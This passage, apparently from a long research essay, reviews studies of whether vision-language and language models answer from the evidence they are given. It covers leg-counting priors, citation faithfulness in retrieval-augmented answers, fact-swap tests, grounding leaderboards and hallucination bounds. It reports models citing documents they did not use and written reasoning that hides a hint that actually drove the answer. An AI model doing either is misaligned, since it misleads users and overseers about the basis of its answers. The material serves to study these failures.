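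This result suggests that the information was present and the model didn't use it, but there are two reasons for caution. If only the five-legged pictures went through the extra editing step, the probe may have detected traces of the editing instead of the fifth leg. The model also counted poorly when it had no familiar answer to give, and was right about only 65.5% of drawings of four or five plain rectangles.

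Another of the team's experiments suggests a failure of perception, at least in one model. They showed o4-mini and GPT-4.1 a normal animal and an altered one, both correctly labelled, and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs.

| Animals' legs | Correct | Familiar but wrong | Wrong in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no help | 9.5% | 79.7% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4.1, examples and hint | 60.8% | 30.4% | 8.8% |
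| o4-mini, no help | 0.2% | 97.3% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, examples and hint | 8.3% | 13.0% | 78.7% |

When given a reason to doubt the familiar answer, GPT-4.1 usually gave the right one. o4-mini also stopped giving the familiar answer, but it usually gave another wrong number instead. It could not count the legs, at least in one look, and its prior had obscured this.

The results of Alzahrani and colleagues also suggest a mixture. On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when the correct number was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy showed no such decline on normal pictures, presumably because a model can give the number of legs on a spider from its training, without counting them. The team also made 14 open models attend more to the parts they were supposed to count. This raised accuracy by 3.3 points, even though the team chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Too little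 attention to those parts therefore seems to explain only a small part of the failure, unless a better method of redirecting attention would raise accuracy much more.

### Models that recognise the scene and follow the caption

Sometimes the wording of the task creates the expectation. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture and a caption with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The caption alone suggests volleyball, but in the picture the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball. For cases in which a model guessed wrong from the caption alone, the team asked yes/no questions to test what the model had recognised. They then compared the cases in which the model kept its wrong guess after receiving the picture with those in which it corrected the guess. The ranges below cover four small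 open models.

| Correct answers to the yes/no questions | Kept the wrong word | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone playing soccer? (Yes) | 64–93% | 78–99% |
| Are the women playing soccer, and the men volleyball? (Yes) | 74–89% | 89–98% |
| Are the women playing volleyball, or the men soccer? (No) | 16–30% | 53–61% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that a caption can override the relevant evidence even when a model recognises that evidence. But the first two rows, where the right answer is always "yes", may overstate how much the models recognised. A model that answered "yes" to every question would score 100% in those rows and 0% in the third. Alzahrani and colleagues left yes/no questions out of their test because models tend to answer "yes". Asking about a sport that nobody in the picture is playing would show how much of the success in the first two rows comes from this tendency.

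The third row separates the two kinds of case best, but partly because it measures the same mistake twice. If a model has written that the women are playing volleyball, we would expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether they are. More surprisingly, the models must often have answered "yes" both when asked whether the women were playing soccer and when asked whether they were playing volleyball.

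### Correcting the prior with examples

If a model can count legs but defaults to the usual number, worked examples might get it to count. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* by placing up to 32 pictures with questions and correct answers in the prompt before the actual question, without changing the model's weights. The main test had 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered ones. The questions were about an animal's number of legs or colour, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faces, and the position of one object relative to another.

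| Change in accuracy with 16 examples, in points | Altered pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B, all tasks | +15.1 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, all tasks | +27.2 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, counting legs | +32.6 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, counting legs | +29.4 | −6.3 |

If the examples had only taught the models how to format an answer, both columns should have improved about equally. Wang and colleagues infer that the large models already had the necessary visual abilities and that the examples helped them disregard the familiar answer. Smaller versions of Qwen3-VL gained less. Even with examples, the models couldn't reliably count 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no familiar answer could interfere, and for some numbers accuracy fell. So a few examples seem to help a model use an ability it already has, but they don't give it one it lacks.

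The examples may also have worked by indicating that about half the pictures in the test were altered, since the team balanced ordinary and altered pictures among them wherever possible. A model that combined its prior with this evidence correctly would then expect more alterations. It would do better on altered pictures and might do slightly worse on ordinary ones, which is what happened when the models counted legs. A set of examples with only ordinary pictures would help separate the two explanations. If it also raised accuracy on altered pictures, the improvement could not be a response to information about how common they are.

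The team also blocked the parts of the model's internal representation of the picture that stood for the familiar thing, such as "peacock". This raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting legs by 14.2 points without any examples, more than blocking the same number of parts at random did. The result shows that recognising the peacock contributes to the error, but not that the model weighs the evidence badly, since even a perfect reasoner would stop expecting two legs if it no longer knew the animal was a bird.

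### Altering one part of the image at a time

Changing the number of legs in a picture shows whether a model's answer depends on the number shown. Other tests remove or replace other parts of a picture to find out what else the answer depends on.

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, used POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture. When they randomly deleted three quarters of the pieces a model divides an image into, two models' accuracy fell by only about 3%. But random deletion leaves some of every part of the picture, and each piece may already contain information from its neighbours, so the models could still have been using the image. The team therefore took pictures that contained the object and changed only that object.

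| What the team did to the object | Models that answered "yes, it is there" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 93–99% |
| Blacked out its exact outline | 67–94% |
| Blacked out the whole rectangle around it | 44–84% |
| Replaced it with something unrelated | 27–63% |

(The figures are shares of answers, and the ranges cover seven models, or six in the last row.)

A "yes" after the first kind of blackout is weak evidence of a fault, because a black patch in the shape of a baseball glove on a player's hand is good evidence that a glove was there. The rectangle hides the shape, so a "yes" has to come from the surroundings. Replacing the object is the strictest of these tests, because the image shows what is there instead and the correct answer is "no". LLaVA-1.5 7B still answered "yes" 63% of the time, and the best model, Qwen3-VL 4B, 27%. Accuracy fell close to chance without a picture, so the models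 did use the pictures, but they relied partly on the scene around the object.

Looking only at a model's answers can also miss the effect of altering an image. Lan and colleagues measured the decision margin, which is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". If blacking out the glove lowers the probability of "yes" from 99% to 60%, the margin falls from about 4.6 to 0.4, but the answer is still "yes". The margins shrank when the team altered the object, often without a change in the answer.

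When several parts of a picture are each enough for the answer, removing one of them may not change the answer, even if the model used it. *Ill-Posed by Design* (Meivar, Perek and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by asking questions that no single clue can settle, such as the height of a microwave in a photograph. A small microwave close to the camera can look the same as a large one further away, so a model has to combine what it learned about microwaves in training with clues from the scene. The team measured objects in 70 cluttered scenes with a tape measure to produce 331 questions, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the measured size.

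They tested 12 open models on the original photographs and on versions that changed one kind of evidence:

- Leaving only the object visible gave significantly better results than leaving a random patch of the same area in 6 of the 12 models, by up to 15.7 points.
- Showing a different object from the same scene, while still asking about the original one, significantly lowered accuracy in 8 models, by up to 20.3 points.
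- Showing a thin ring of the surroundings as well as the object significantly helped 5 models, by up to 6.7 points.
- Enlarging or shrinking the object changed the answers, but not consistently in the direction of the change.
- Bending the straight lines of the scene, which distorts its perspective, made little difference.

The second result is evidence that many models' answers depend on which object is visible, even when the question names it. The last two results suggest that the models make little use of the geometry a surveyor would start from. They seem mostly to recognise the object and recall its usual size. This fits another of the team's findings, that ChatGPT 5.5 was right 36.9% of the time without the pictures, compared with 30.8% for the best open models with them and 39.3% for one human estimator. But ChatGPT may have learned more about the sizes of things, so this comparison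 doesn't show that the pictures were no help to the open models.

### When following the prior is rational

Someone could defend the models by pointing out that dogs almost never have five legs. Suppose the odds before looking are 10,000 to 1 that a dog in a photograph has four legs and not five, and that what the model can make out favours five by 1,000 to 1. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{four} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{five} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{10{,}000}{1} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{10}{1}$$

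"Four" is still the better answer, with a probability of about 91%. An apparent fifth leg is more likely to be a tail, a shadow or another dog's leg than a real one. A model that always answered from its first impression would make more mistakes on ordinary photographs than one that followed its prior.

People also rely on expectation when they see little. In the study by Vo and colleagues, people who saw an altered animal for only a fifth of a second were right half the time, and familiar answers were common. After two seconds they had almost stopped giving them. The models' answers changed much less when the pictures improved, with average accuracy rising only from 15.4% to 18.3% when the team tripled the width of the images. (Enlarging a picture may not add much detail, so this is a weaker test than giving people more time.)

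The defence depends on both numbers in the calculation, and either can change. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Odds of four before looking | Evidence for five | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred holiday photograph | 10,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | Four, by 10 to 1 |
| Clear photograph, legs well apart | 10,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 | Five, by 100 to 1 |
| Somebody asks how many legs this dog has | 20 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | Five, by 50 to 1 |
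| Test set in which half the dogs have five legs | 1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | Five, by 1,000 to 1 |

When a picture is clear enough that anyone can count the legs and check the count, the evidence can outweigh even a very strong prior. A model that still answers "four" may be treating a clear signal as noise, which is Siegel's criticism of Jill.

The third row concerns the question. People rarely ask how many legs a dog in a photograph has unless something looks odd. If they are 500 times as likely to ask when the dog has five legs as when it has four, the question reduces the odds of four legs rather than five from 10,000 to 1 to 20 to 1. A model that uses the odds for all photographs is using the wrong population, like the X-ray classifier that used its training odds in the clinic.

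The last row may be unfair to the models, because they can't know how common alterations are in a test set unless someone tells them. An evidentialist could say that a model's answer was justified by the evidence it had, however often that answer was wrong in the test. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore told the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Average accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Suppose the models took this to mean that only one picture in 20 was altered. The prior odds would then favour four by 19 to 1, and evidence favouring five by 1,000 to 1 would change them to about 53 to 1 in favour of five. Models with such evidence that weighed it properly would have switched almost every time. So either the models got much weaker evidence from these clear pictures than people do, or they failed to weigh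 it properly, and the evidentialist defence doesn't excuse either failure.

Vo and colleagues told their five models not to assume anything from prior knowledge and to answer only from what was visible. The question was then only about the picture, regardless of what is likely in the world. This instruction did no better, raising the models' average accuracy from 17.05% to 18.92%.

For an ordinary photograph of a dog, the answer "four" can even be grounded, because it depends on the animal looking like a dog, which makes four legs very likely. It is also safe, since a five-legged dog is not a close possibility. But the answer doesn't depend on how many legs the picture shows, so it is useless to someone looking for exceptions. Suppose a garage photographs wheels to check for missing nuts. A model that always reports the usual number will nearly always be right but will never find a missing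 nut, just as the program that called every patient healthy never found a sick one. Models seem to be weakest at noticing missing parts. In the tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, models gave the familiar number for 64–67% of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22–36% of those with a part added.

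## Language models that answer from supplied documents

Documents can contradict a model's training just as pictures can, and they are now the main evidence that many language models receive. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages that bear on the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer that cites them. The system that Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, tested works like this:

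1. The developers cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens and put the page's title at the head of each one.
2. For each question, a keyword search finds 30 passages, and a second program picks the best five.
3. The model receives the question and the five passages. It predicts which of them are relevant and which it should cite.
4. It writes an answer without citations, then writes it again with a number after each statement to show the source.

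A model given documents can also draw on what it learned in training, so a correct answer with a suitable citation could have come from either source. In some other systems, the model writes the answer first and a program then searches for a document that matches it. Such a citation can't show where the answer came from, because the model wrote the answer without using the document.

### Four combinations of support and dependence

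Wallat and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" In their example, document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 only mentions that Berlin has the best night-life. A model that answers "Berlin" could have got there in at least four ways. (The detail about Bonn is invented.)

| How the model arrived at "Berlin" | Cites | Document supports the answer | Answer depended on the document |
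|---|---|---|---|
| It took the name from document 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| It used its memory, then cited a document that agreed | 1 | Yes | No |
| Bonn and Berlin seemed about equally likely, and the mention of Berlin in document 2 tipped the balance | 2 | No | Yes |
| It used its memory, then cited a document that contained the word "Berlin" | 2 | No | No |

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced the statement. Only the first row meets both conditions. The second and fourth rows are cases of what they call post-rationalisation, in which the model already has its answer and then selects a document to cite for it.

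The models in the first two rows produce the same text, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the answer and the document. *GT-FENG* (2026) shows more generally that if two sources share a value, no procedure that uses only the question, the answer and the list of sources can determine which source the answer came from. But a tester can change document 1 to "The capital of Germany is Hamburg" and ask again. The model in the first row will now answer "Hamburg", while the model in the second row will still answer "Berlin".

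### Checking that the documents support the answer

Most measures test only whether the source supports the answer. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which a statement meets if it is true according to a given source. They had people apply it to conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables. Later researchers often replaced the people with an entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

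AIS is a weaker standard than support in the sense used so far, because a statement can meet it by following from a document that is wrong. For example, "The capital of Germany is Hamburg" meets AIS if the source is the altered document 1. AIS also places no condition on how the model produced the statement.

FACTS Grounding applies a similar standard to long answers. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, each containing a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. Other language models judge the responses, and a response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. Responses too vague to help the user fail, since a model could otherwise score well by saying almost nothing. A response counts as "grounded" if its claims follow from the document, whether or not the model used the document to produce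 them.

In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues kept the examples but replaced the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%, followed by GPT-5 at 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 at 62.1%, GPT-5.1 at 50.0% and o3 at 36.2%. These results date from December 2025 and don't cover the newest models. The top score at launch, 83.6%, isn't comparable because the judges were different. Gemini 3 Pro was worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at keeping to a document, even though it was much better at answering factual questions from memory (76.4% against 63.2%).

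A response fails if it contains a single unsupported claim, so the scores make individual claims look less well supported than they are. A response with ten claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being supported, passes about 74% of the time.

The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, and their published figures imply the following.

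| | GPT-5 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the human rating | 72% | 76% |
| Accepted responses that people rated as grounded | 73% | 83% |
| Rejected responses that people rated as ungrounded | 68% | 49% |

People had rated 79% of the responses as grounded, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often than either model did. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose the judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses. If the error rates in the table held for every model, a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78%, and one with no grounded responses would score about 42%. On that assumption, 74.2% is close to the highest possible score. But the rates probably vary between models, and o3's 36.2% is below the calculated minimum, perhaps because the judges found many of its responses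 too vague. Small differences in score on this leaderboard may be due more to the judges than to the models being tested.

### Whether the documents could settle the question

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) test whether the documents supplied with a question contain enough information for a definite and plausible answer. They call this sufficient context, and they test for it before looking at any response. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in and the document places him in Paris, the context is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the document adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

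The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a program can apply it to questions whose answers nobody has checked. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied it to 115 deliberately difficult cases and agreed with human labels on 93% of them. Joren and colleagues then used the model to sort questions from three standard collections. In one, Musique, the documents were insufficient for more than half the questions.

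Leading models still correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. The researchers think that most of these answers came from memory, but they also found other explanations. A guess on a yes/no question is right half the time, and a document may supply one missing fact that the model can combine with facts it already knows. In the second case, the answer depends on the document even though the document alone isn't enough to answer the question.

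Adding documents also made models decline less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is appropriate, since the documents made more questions answerable. But when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining, and they gave some wrong answers even when it was sufficient.

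A model that declines whenever the context is insufficient loses all the correct answers it would have given in those cases. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to predict which answers would be wrong. Withholding those answers raised the share of correct answers among the rest by 2–10%. For someone who wants only answers that the documents support, declining whenever the context is insufficient is better, because it withholds answers that come from memory or lucky guesses.

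### Where models attach citations

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They had it answer real questions with citations, then took a short statement for which it had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for the same statement. In each version of the test, the statement reappeared in the new answer in 63–70% of cases. The figures below are shares of those cases.

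| Document to which they added the words | Cited for the statement |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the figure comes from documents altered to attract a citation, so it isn't the rate for the model's ordinary citations. The original source also remained available, so the model may have taken the answer from it and cited the altered document as well. And when a document is already about penguins, adding the words "Emperor penguin" may make it look like genuine support. The 12% for random documents is the clearest sign that the model cites by matching words.

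van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for such matching inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question once with a relevant one-sentence document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. Next they copied some of the internal numbers from one run into the other and measured how far this changed the model's preference between opening a citation and ending the sentence.

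Copying the numbers at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The model seems to mark the name as one that also occurs in the document, and later layers use this mark to determine whether the model cites. The numbers at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most important. The researchers also restored more than 90% of missing citations, with hardly any effect on the answers, by making the parts that promote citing 1.2 times as strong. So in this model, citing is partly a separate process from answering, rather than a record of where the answer came from. The evidence comes from a small model reading very short documents, and larger models may cite differently.

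### Swapping a fact in the documents

Changing a fact in the documents tests more directly whether the answer depends on them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) adapted a method that Longpre and others introduced in 2021. They chose a number, usually a year, that appeared both in a model's answer and in the five passages it had received, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had followed the passages. If it gave the original number, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

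When the supplied passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. When the passages said the Seljuk Empire was founded in 1866, the same model wrote 1037 and cited two passages for that date.

The team tested six open models on 800 questions each. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the share of claims that came from memory rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, 15.7%, despite being smaller than the largest Qwen model, so how a model is trained seems to matter at least as much as its size. The four larger models cited a source for 89–100% of their claims from memory, about as often as for their other claims, so readers could not tell from a citation whether a claim came from memory.

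An earlier version of the experiment produced rates about twice as high in some cases, because the team had changed the number in each passage but not in its title. The rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, was 18.7% instead of 8.2%. If a model took "2016" from the title "2016 Summer Olympics", it had used the document, but the team counted its answer as coming from memory.

The rate also depends on how large the change is.

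| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model trained on good evidence that the iPhone appeared in 2007 should doubt a document that gives 1967. As with the dog that seems to have five legs, a strong prior can outweigh the evidence, and a more absurd document deserves less weight. For some of these answers, the model may therefore have considered the passage and rejected it. Abbas and colleagues accept this and treat the smallest change as the nearest thing to a pure test of where the answer came from.

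It may be reasonable for a model to reject the document, but not to cite it for the rejected date. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the date in the passages, added the one it remembered, and pointed out that the source might be wrong. This is better because it tells the user what is in the document and why to doubt it. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as following the passages, and leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

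### Answers the model would have given anyway

Abbas and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without any passages. It still produced the original number for 220 of 425 claims, so it didn't need the documents to give that answer for about half of them. But when the passages contained a different number, it gave that number for 191 of those 220 claims.

As with images, removing the document shows less than changing it. In the 191 cases, the passage meets both of McCain's conditions for being a reason, since changing it changed the answer and the false number had no other source. Those answers were based on the passage even though the model would have given them without it. The citation is misleading in the other 29 cases.

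Answers from memory are hard to detect without swapping facts, because a model often follows the passage even when it could have answered without it. Among the signals that Abbas and colleagues compared, one of the best was how much the documents change the model's probabilities at the disputed number. If the probabilities hardly change, the model could have produced the number without the documents, but it may still have followed them. On average across the six models, the signal ranked a claim from memory above a claim from the passages about 79% of the time.

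Since most claims do come from the passages, even a fairly good signal raises many false alarms. If missing a claim from memory is c times as bad as a false alarm, flagging claims is worthwhile only when

$$\text{share of flags that are right} > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

If a false flag is as bad as a miss, flagging is worthwhile only when more than half of the flags are right. No model reached that level, and the best model's flags were right 45% of the time. If a miss is three times as bad as a false flag, the threshold falls to a quarter.

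Abbas and colleagues also report that entailment models were no better than chance at telling claims made from memory apart from claims drawn from the passages. They attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and cites a passage that agrees with it. This explanation is sound for ordinary use, where such a passage exists, but it doesn't fit their experiment, because they had removed the original number from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory had its number in the cited passage, while 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages did, so checking for the number would have separated the two kinds almost perfectly. The result shows that these entailment models fail to detect altered dates, which is a reason to distrust them as tests of whether a passage supports a claim, too.

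The figures cover only claims containing a number that the tester could swap. They also come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, but that trend may not hold for models many times larger.

### Stated reasons and actual reasons

Besides citing a source, a model can give the basis of its answer in the chain of reasoning that many models now write before they answer. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers gave such models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular option. They then examined the cases in which adding the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the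 rest, it presented the hinted answer as if it followed from the question alone.

Other results are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than models not trained to reason, but the comparison used only one kind of hint on one test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. One sign is that a model answers "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. Models that reason before answering were more faithful in that study, but not entirely faithful.

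The reason a model gives for an answer is weak evidence of how it reached that answer, because the model produces both by predicting text. It has learned what good explanations look like from people's writing and ratings. The people who rate an explanation can't see the computation behind the answer, so training can make explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

Reasoning written before the answer has some influence on it, because the model takes its own earlier text as input. Researchers can measure that influence by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, as one group did with Claude models. If the answer changes, it depends on the part they removed or changed. But a hint in the prompt may have shaped every step, so an answer can depend on the written reasoning and also on something the reasoning doesn't mention.

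### What a user who checks the source needs

A lawyer who opens a cited judgment and finds the claim there has good reason to believe it, whether or not the model used the judgment to produce its answer. Scholars often remember a fact first and look up the reference afterwards, and their readers don't object. On this view, a user who can check the citation needs the cited document to support the answer, but the answer need not have depended on that document.

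This seems right for a claim that she has checked in a source she can assess. If the model remembered the answer from a different source, a correct citation may even be worth more than an ordinary one, because she then has two sources instead of one. Perhaps more often, though, the model learned the fact from the same Wikipedia page that it now cites, so she still has only one source.

The reply is weaker for users who lack the expertise to assess the documents themselves, and van Dort and Heuss point out that citations matter most to these users. A patient who asks about drug interactions may take the citation after the answer as proof that someone has looked the matter up.

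A user who reads the cited passage can still overestimate how well it supports the model's answer if the model chose the passage because it agreed. Suppose a passage states a given claim 60% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. If the user picks one passage at random and finds the claim there, the odds that it is true go up by a factor of 12. If the model instead searches five independent passages for one that agrees with its answer, it will find one 99% of the time if the claim is true and 23% of the time if it is false, so finding one raises the odds by a factor of only about 4.4. Starting from even odds, the claim is then 81% likely to be true, compared with 92% for the passage picked at random. The user can avoid this mistake by reading all five passages, but few people who ask a model a question want to read all of its sources.

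Dependence matters most to the people deciding whether to install the system. Suppose a drug's maximum daily dose was 40 mg when the developers trained the model, and the regulator later lowers it to 20 mg. The hospital replaces the old guideline in its collection with the new one. A model that follows the guideline now answers 20 mg, while one that relies on what it learned in training still answers 40 mg and cites the new guideline. A doctor who opens the guideline will catch the error, but one in a hurry may not open it. Before the change, both models gave the same answer with the same correct citation, so a test of support would not have helped the hospital choose between them. The hospital could have found the difference by changing the dose in a copy of the guideline and checking whether each model's answer changed.

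## Language models that answer from training alone

If a user asks a language model for someone's birthday without supplying a document, the prompt contains no evidence for any particular date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

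As with the capital of Italy, any support for the answer has to come from the training text. So we have to ask whether that text contained good evidence for the date, and whether the answer depended on that evidence.

### Generating answers and recognising valid ones

Researchers call a plausible but false output a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, would produce hallucinations even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof links generating answers to the easier task of telling valid answers from errors. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid answers and half are randomly chosen errors. Any language model can take this test if we count it as accepting each answer to which it gives more than a certain probability. For birthdays the threshold is 1 in 364, because each person has 364 wrong dates.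 The model's error rate when it generates answers then satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where |V| is the largest number of valid answers to any question, |E| is the smallest number of wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration.

Suppose users ask about 1,000 people equally often, and the model has memorised the birthdays of the 800 who appear in its training text, so it classifies dates for them correctly. For each of the other 200, it accepts some share q of the possible dates but cannot favour the true one. It therefore rejects the true date with probability 1 − q and accepts a random false date with probability q. Since true and false items are equally common, it misclassifies half the items about these 200 people whatever q is, or 10% of all items. The formula therefore implies wrong answers to about 20%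 of the questions. The term |V|/|E| lowers this by only about half a percentage point, since each question has two valid answers (the date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones.

A model can avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it will then be badly miscalibrated. If "I don't know" is the answer to 10% of such questions in the training text and the model gives it 100% of the time, δ is 90%. Pretraining tends to reduce gaps like this, because a model that gives its favoured answers too much or too little probability overall could lower its training error just by rescaling those probabilities.

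A calibrated model can invent a birthday even when its probabilities fit its evidence, as they do if it gives each date a probability of 1 in 365. The problem arises when the software picks one date and prints it as a plain answer. An evidentialist would suspend judgement, as we should about whether the number of ducks is odd or even. The model's even spread of probabilities resembles suspended judgement, but its text doesn't show it.

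### Facts that appear once in the training text

A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can be used to estimate how often birthdays missing from a training text will come up, even though nobody can list them. The chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a text mentions Einstein's birthday four times, Marie Curie's three times, and three other people's once each. Three of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear once, so the chance that the next mention is of somebody new is about 30%.

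Kalai and colleagues use this share as a lower bound on errors, as Kalai and Vempala did in a simpler setting in 2024. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a base model (one that has only been pretrained) to be wrong about at least 20% of birthday facts. Strictly, the share is of mentions rather than people, so it is 30% in the small example, even though 60% of the people appear once.

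In the proof, the errors fall on people who never appear in the training data. The number of people who appear once only indicates how often the questions are about people who never appear. A model could memorise an obituary after a single reading, so it needn't make errors about the people who appear once.

The full bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If the share is 20% and calibration is perfect, the minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for a million, while for 100,000 the bound sets no minimum above zero. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model can come close to the bound by memorising every birthday in the text and guessing all dates with equal probability for everyone else.

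The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, that users ask about people as often as the text mentions them, and that each question has one correct answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Birthdays fit the last assumption well, but sums don't, because a model that has learned to add can answer sums it has never seen. The error rate would probably be higher if the training text contained errors or if each fact could be stated in several ways, so the theorem describes a favourable case in those two respects.

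The bound also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that answered only from a fixed list of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, makes the same point but adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

### Tests and extensions of the bound

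In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by varying how often facts appeared in training. They began with simple models that predict each item in a record about a film from the item before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the share of false records can be lower than the share of facts seen once without contradicting the theorem.

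They then trained small language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced T5-Small's share of false biographies by roughly 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased false output, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study for the journal, so it isn't an entirely independent check of their theory.

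Repeating an example adds no evidence, just as a second copy of a newspaper adds none. It helps because the model, when it writes freely, becomes more likely to produce biographies it has learned well. In the T5-Small experiment, errors on direct questions about the people fell only slightly with repetition and then levelled off, while without it they kept falling. Repetition therefore does little for a user who wants to know about a particular person.

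Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid hallucinations, even though the bound weakens as miscalibration grows. If a model makes statements that aren't in its training data, and nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another, it will very probably make false ones, calibrated or not. Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps making such statements. However, the framework defines "true" narrowly, so a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is correct.

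In science, some unseen statements are much more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a "frontier" of statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If a fraction γ of what a model proposes from the frontier is true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood. When γ is 20%, that is one discovery for every four falsehoods. The team trained models on data about materials and gene regulation, and tested whether they could produce results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more discoveries.

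An answer can thus have support even if no training document states it. A chemical formula that resembles many known ones may be a reasonable conjecture. But knowing thousands of other people's birthdays gives no reason to prefer one date over another for Adam Kalai's.

### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers can train a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give it no credit for doing so. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong. Under that scheme, even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

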